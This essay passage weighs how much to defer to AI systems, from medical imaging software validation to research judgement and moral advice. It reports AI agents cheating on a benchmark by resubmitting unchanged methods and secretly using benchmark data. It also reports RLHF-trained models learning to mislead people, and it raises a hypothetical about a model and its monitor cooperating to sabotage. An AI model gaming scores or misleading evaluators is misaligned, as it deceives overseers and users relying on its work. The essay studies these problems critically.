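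In a paper for a September meeting of Asian and Pacific authorities, EASA (2026) also links the amount of evidence needed to the amount of deference. A tool may need no formal approval if people fully and independently verify its output. If they rely on its output in work that affects safety without that check, the evidence should match the risk. By that standard, a radiologist who reads every scan herself before consulting her software needs much less evidence about it than a night team that looks only at the scans it marks.

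EASA's rules are still proposals. The agency published draft specifications in November 2025 and a new draft of its guidance in June 2026. Bailey (2025), in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*, reported that a further proposal, planned for 2026, would apply the framework to particular areas of aviation.

Hospitals could copy the idea of a declared domain, although patients are harder to describe completely than altitudes, runways and weather. Even an incomplete written domain would prevent the more obvious mistakes, such as using software on children when it was tested only on adults.

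### Can hospitals afford to retest?

Many people in medicine think heavy testing requirements would do harm. Device makers oppose universal monitoring rules, and MedTech Dive quotes their trade group, AdvaMed, as saying duplicate requirements could undermine safety and innovation. The companies would save money by winning this argument, but American hospitals make a similar one. 24x7's *AHA Urges FDA to Adopt Risk-Based Oversight of AI-Enabled Medical Devices* reports that the hospitals' association wants closer monitoring only for riskier devices, because time, staff and money are limited. Coleman (2025), in *Targeted Postmarket Surveillance*, adds that most hospitals won't do the monitoring if it is too expensive.

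Delay can also lead to deaths. If new software improved detection as much as it did in the Swedish trial, a service that screens 50,000 women a year would find about 70 more cancers a year. Every six months of further testing would then delay detection for about 35 women.

An update can also make software worse. Suppose a new version has an 80% chance of finding ten more cancers a month than the old one, and a 20% chance of missing 20 more. Assume that any test correctly shows whether the new version is better, and that the service goes back to the old version as soon as it discovers that the new one is worse.

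| Policy | Average gain in cancers found in the first year |
|---|---|
| Release at once, with no monitoring | 48 |
| Release at once, and detect a bad version after three months | 84 |
| Test for one month, then release if good | 88 |
| Test for three months, then release if good | 72 |

With these invented figures, a short test is best, but releasing the software at once and monitoring it is better than a long test. If monitoring could detect a bad version within one month, releasing at once would be best, with a gain of 92. So the trade that the FDA asks about can be good where errors are found quickly. Breast screening is a poor candidate unless specialists regularly reread a sample of the mammograms that the software cleared, because a missed cancer may otherwise take a year or two to appear.

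The objection is therefore right about full revalidation after every change, but other tests take much less work. After an update, a hospital can run the old and new versions on 10,000 stored scans and have specialists read only the ones on which the two disagree. Suppose they disagree on 150, and the new version is right on 100 of these and the old one on 50. The new version is then 0.5 percentage points more accurate across all 10,000 scans, and the specialists have read only 150. This can't show how either version would do on a new kind of patient, but it can show whether a routine update has made the system less accurate on the kinds of patients in the stored scans.

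Coleman proposes concentrating monitoring on devices that are both unpredictable and able to do serious harm. This seems a sensible way to divide a fixed budget, but it requires knowing in advance which devices are unpredictable. Among the hosted language models, less precise weights did no measurable harm, while an obscure limit on output length did a great deal. A few random checks on the supposedly safe devices would take little effort and could catch similar surprises.

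A hospital that has stopped deferring to the software can still use it as an extra reader, as the Hungarian clinics did. Patients then benefit from what the software finds while the hospital collects new cases.

Small hospitals have the hardest time, since one may not see 300 broken necks in a decade. They could share results, as long as they give another hospital's cases less weight than their own, as they would an old record. If a neighbour with the same scanner and software version has 600 relevant cases, a small hospital might count each as a third of one of its own. It would then use its own few dozen cases mainly to check whether a third was too much weight.

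## Trust where answers cannot be checked

All these tests depend on someone eventually finding out whether the system was right. A missed broken neck is usually discovered, even at a small hospital that sees very few. But people also ask AI systems questions whose answers nobody can check, such as which research project deserves funding, or whether to tell a friend about her husband's affair. They often ask because the system has done so well on questions whose answers someone could check.

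This is a change of task, and the usual remedies don't work for it. Reweighting an old test can't help with cases of a kind the test left out. A hospital can fill such a gap by testing its software on some children's scans, but a research funder can't collect 300 proposals with the correct verdicts, because nobody knows them. Monitoring for errors also fails, because the count of known errors stays at zero however bad the advice is.

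There is also reason to expect AI systems to be worse at questions whose answers cannot be checked. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) explains that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding its successful attempts, has driven progress in coding and mathematics, where software can check the solutions. The method is harder to use where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm. So whether answers can be checked affects how good a system becomes at a task, as well as how well people can measure its performance. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress mainly on measures of programming and mathematics, and warns that progress on other tasks may not have sped up in the same way.

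Answers can be checked to different degrees. A funder may learn in ten years whether a project worked, but will never learn what a rejected project would have achieved. For some moral questions, people can't agree on what would count as a check.

### Proofs that need no trust

Lean is a programming language in which people can write mathematical proofs for a computer to check. A small core program accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms by fixed rules. If an AI writes a proof and Lean accepts it, a mathematician can believe the theorem without deferring to the AI. She still has to trust the core program and check that the formal statement means what she thinks it means, because a faulty definition can turn a hard theorem into a trivial one. But reading the definitions is usually far less work than reading the proof.

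A long record of such proofs is therefore weak evidence about the AI's judgement elsewhere. Suppose only 5% of a system's attempts at a certain kind of problem are right, but it makes 60 independent attempts at each problem and Lean rejects the wrong ones. It will find a correct proof for about 95% of the problems, and its published record will contain no errors. If someone then asks it a question in a field with no checker, its single answer has a 5% chance of being right, even if the system is as good at that subject as at mathematics.

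The record is some evidence of good judgement, because nobody finds a long proof by trying steps at random, so a system that finds many must be good at guessing which steps are promising. But that is skill at predicting what will work in mathematics. Lean can't determine whether a theorem was worth proving or whether its assumptions fit the world. Suppose an AI proves that a monitoring scheme catches every attempt at sabotage by a model, provided that the model and the monitor don't cooperate. Lean can confirm that the conclusion follows from the assumptions, but whether real models would cooperate is still a matter of judgement.

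### Research with a score

Some research on AI alignment (making AI systems behave as people intend) also has a built-in check, though a looser one than Lean. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave AI agents ten measurable faults to reduce in small open models, including deception and flattery. Five agents worked on each fault in parallel. Each agent proposed a training method, ran it for about half an hour, saw the model's scores on three to five benchmarks, and tried again, repeating this for up to 48 hours.

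The best methods reduced all ten faults. They also worked on a benchmark that the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Twenty-eight researchers, averaging two and a half years in AI safety, contributed ideas for reducing seven of the faults, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven.

The comparison favours the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The human researchers had up to eight hours to work out an idea and couldn't revise it after seeing a score. For three of the seven faults, no human idea that left the model's general abilities intact scored above zero. The agents' result is also the highest of about 150 noisy scores. If 150 methods were equally good and the measurement error was typically three points, the top score would be about eight points too high. The unseen benchmark removes some of this worry.

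Some agents cheated, for instance by resubmitting an unchanged method hoping for a luckier score, or by secretly using benchmark data. The researchers excluded 2.4% of 1,601 runs for cheating. They could recognise it because the task had explicit rules and a score, which a question about research strategy would lack.

A company that tests one of these methods before adopting it needs to defer very little to the agents. The experiment is good evidence that agents can find fixes for a fault that people have already learned to measure. But people chose the ten faults and the benchmarks, so the results don't show whether agents would have chosen well. As frmsaul (2026) argues in *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, humans still have to decide which numbers are worth raising.

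### Whether the gap is growing

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) reports a test in which agents had no score to raise. They received the central questions of two unpublished papers, six days, and thousands of dollars' worth of computing, and the papers' authors graded the results. The agents did all the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on the questions, and the authors rejected both of the agents' papers. The test covered only two cases, and authors may be hard on an approach that differs from their own.

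But other results from late 2026 are similar. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that Epoch AI tried six models on its own work and none met its standard for employees. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, compared models with a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies than those he had published, but mostly failed to pick better questions.

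Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. Their evidence includes the two rejected papers, which came from their own project. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report for the evaluator METR that models are getting better at hard-to-score tasks too, though their performance on some of these was still low. According to Newsroom America, METR's staff judged none of the model-designed evaluations useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

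Todd (2026), in *"Unverifiable" tasks won't stop AI progress*, objects that people who cite such failures confuse being worse at something with not improving at it. He puts AI only a couple of years behind on tasks that are harder to verify. This is compatible with a growing gap. If scores rose from 40 to 90 on checkable tasks and from 20 to 35 on open-ended ones, both would have improved a great deal while the gap grew from 20 points to 55. (The size of the gap also depends on how testers scale the two scores.)

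A funder deciding whether to defer to the model today needs to know whether it judges proposals better than she does. Neither trend matters much to that decision. The rate of progress is relevant mainly to how soon she should compare their judgement again.

### Agreement with experts

The most obvious substitute for an answer key is expert opinion. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked AI safety researchers to score research proposals, discuss their disagreements in pairs, and score again. They kept 92 pairs of proposals that a researcher had confidently scored at least two points apart on a five-point scale. Other researchers' scores agreed with that researcher's preference an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with it 60% of the time.

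The margin of error was about ten points, so Fable 5 may have done little better than guessing. Almost every model scored within the range that guessing could plausibly produce. These included Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents, so strong general ability did not lead to agreement with experts, at least on this test.

The comparison may not have been a fair test of either the researchers or Fable 5. A reader commenting on *TASTE* estimated that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and noted that Fable 5 used very little text to reason. Fable 5 did better, at 69%, on pairs of proposals that answered different questions. When both answered the same question, models seemed to pay too much attention to how closely each proposal fitted it.

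Even a perfect judge would not match all of the researchers' labels. Suppose one proposal in each pair is better, and the researchers are equally good at spotting it and make mistakes independently. Agreement of 77% then means that each researcher is right about 87% of the time, so a perfect judge would match only about 87% of the labels. A model that matched 60% would be right about 64% of the time. If the researchers are misled by the same fashion, they will agree with one another more often, but a perfect judge will match fewer of their labels. The test therefore can't identify a model that has become better than the experts.

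The selection of pairs also matters, because the benchmark leaves out most of the proposals that divide experts, and those are the ones on which a funder would most like help. Before discussion, and without the filter for confidence, the researchers agreed only 53% of the time.

A model's verdict can also depend on how someone asks for it. *SoundnessBench* (2026) compared models' verdicts on research proposals with those of experts. With a standard prompt, Llama 3.3, an older open model, approved all the sound proposals but rejected only 5.4% of the unsound ones. With a harsher prompt, it rejected 55.6% of the unsound proposals but approved only 74.4% of the sound ones.

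### Forecasts that later resolve

Some judgements about research can be checked later. *TastyBench* had models predict which papers would gather citations fastest, and leading models were quite bad at it. *TastyBench* also suggests that citations may be a poor measure of a project's value, and a fashionable paper can attract more of them than a sound one.

Wen and colleagues (2025) used a clearer outcome in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*. They asked which of two research ideas scored higher on benchmarks when people tried them. For ideas about language processing, a specially trained system picked the winner 64.4% of the time and human experts 48.9% of the time. This is a problem for using agreement with experts as the test, because a system that agreed perfectly with these experts would have done no better than a coin toss.

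*IdeaTaste* (2026) tests foresight on a larger scale. Six models read the literature up to 2025 and wrote more than 90,000 research proposals, which the researchers compared with papers published in 2026. The models could match the tasks and methods that each field took up, but rarely the concrete approaches. Experts who rated proposals without knowing who had written them gave the lowest ratings to those that no human paper shared. This makes it less likely that the unmatched proposals were good ideas that everyone overlooked, though some might have been.

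In the same ratings, AI proposals came closest to the human papers in presentation and were furthest behind in expected success. A reader who can judge the writing but not the idea may therefore overrate them.

Forecasts are also hard to score once people act on them. Suppose a funder follows a model's advice, funds 20 of 100 proposals, and 12 succeed. That 60% success rate doesn't show that the advice was good, because perhaps 70% of the rejected proposals would have succeeded too. She could estimate their success rate by funding a few of them at random, if her board agreed to pay for them.

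### Success on easier versions

Testers can also look for a checkable question that resembles the one they care about. *TasteVal* (2026), for example, compares AI systems with human experts on "experimental research taste", roughly the ability to judge which experiments are worth running. According to analyses cited by Hall and Myers, this ability has been doubling in AI systems about every three months since late 2025 and already exceeds that of the human experts used for comparison. If so, AI systems can exercise some judgement in research as well as carry out instructions.

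But choosing the next experiment towards a fixed goal may take a different skill from choosing the goal. Hall and Myers' models were good at designing studies but much worse at picking questions, so a funder who had tested them only on design would have overestimated how well they picked questions.

Several different easier versions are better evidence than one. Chen and colleagues found that agents' improvements to a model generalised when the agents had to raise its score on several benchmarks at once, but not when they worked on a single benchmark. Testers could also sort questions by how long they take to resolve. If a model is right 90% of the time on questions that resolve in a day, 80% on those that take a month and 70% on those that take a year, its accuracy on questions that never resolve is probably nearer 60% than 90%. This is only an extrapolation, and it assumes that slow questions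 and questions that never resolve are hard for similar reasons.

### Calibrated confidence

A model is well calibrated if about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. A user could then defer to its confident answers and research the rest herself. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) measured the average gap between GPT-4's confidence and its accuracy on multiple-choice questions. The gap was 0.7 percentage points before the company trained the model to be a helpful assistant, and 7.4 points afterwards. The model is obsolete, but the result shows that later training can spoil calibration.

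Researchers can measure calibration only where they know the answers. If a model gives verdicts on research strategy with 80% confidence, they can't count how many were right. A model can also be well calibrated but useless. For example, one that gives each proposal in a pair a 50% chance of being the better one is perfectly calibrated, but it doesn't help anyone choose between them.

When users cannot check a model's answers, they can still check whether those answers contradict each other. Suppose a model gives proposal A a 70% chance of being better than proposal B, but gives B a 60% chance of being better when B is listed first. The two chances add up to 130%, so at least one is wrong. Failing this test is an undercutting defeater for both verdicts. Passing it is weaker evidence that the model is reliable, because a model can be consistently wrong.

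### Arguments a person can follow

Someone who can check the steps of an argument, as with a proof, has less need to trust whoever produced it. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan and colleagues (2024) asked people questions about stories they weren't allowed to read. Two AI models argued for opposite answers, and software checked that their quotations from the story were genuine. People chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without help.

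The researchers knew the answers and hid them from the judges, so they could test whether debate leads people to the truth when they can't look it up. But every answer was in the story, and a genuine quotation from it could often settle the question. Arguments about which research is wise rarely include such decisive evidence.

People may also accept an argument because it is persuasive. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained models on human approval, a standard method. The models became better at convincing people but not at the tasks. People with only a few minutes to check accepted wrong answers more often than before the training, by 24 percentage points on reading questions and 18 on programming.

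*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) applies this worry to safety research done by AI. The results might look compelling and still contain errors that neither people nor other agents notice. Developers would then be wrongly confident that their next system was safe. Having more agents review the work helps only if they don't miss the same errors.

For the same reason, several kinds of indirect evidence may together justify little more trust than one kind alone. Suppose an adviser with sound judgement has a 90% chance of passing a test of agreement with experts, and an unsound one has a 30% chance. Starting from even odds, a pass raises the probability that the adviser is sound to 75%. Passing a second, independent test with the same pass rates would raise it to 90%. But if good writing helps an adviser pass both tests, a second pass may leave the probability near 75%. Good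 writing can't make a forecast come true, so a few forecasts with known outcomes may add more evidence than approval from another panel of experts.

### Moral advice

On moral questions even the experts' authority is disputed, and the best-known studies of AI advice measure how good people think it is. For *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (2025), Dillion and colleagues used 50 dilemmas from The Ethicist, a *New York Times* advice column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. Americans rated GPT-4o's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than the column's.

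"Correct" here means that readers judged the answer to be correct. When laypeople gave three chatbots' medical answers similar ratings, physicians could point out differences the laypeople had missed. No panel of ethicists has that kind of authority over a moral dilemma, so a study like this can establish that people would probably trust the model, but it can't establish that they should.

A contradiction can still show that trust is misplaced. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023), in *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, asked ChatGPT several times whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five, and it argued for both sides. They then showed each of 767 Americans one of these answers and asked them to judge such a case. The participants' judgements moved towards the advice they had read, even when they knew it came from a chatbot, and 80% said they would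 have judged the same way without it. If the question has a right answer, ChatGPT led some of these people away from it. Newer models may contradict themselves less, which would make bad advice harder to spot.

Human advisers rarely have a checked record on moral questions either, so rejecting an AI's advice for that reason alone would mean rejecting most advice from friends and priests. It is more useful to consider each part of the advice separately. Suppose a woman asks a chatbot whether to move her father into a care home. She can look up what it tells her about costs and the law. If it suggests asking her father what he wants, she can judge for herself whether that matters, now that someone has raised it. Only its verdict on whether to move him would require her to defer, and she has very little evidence that the chatbot is better placed than she is to decide that.
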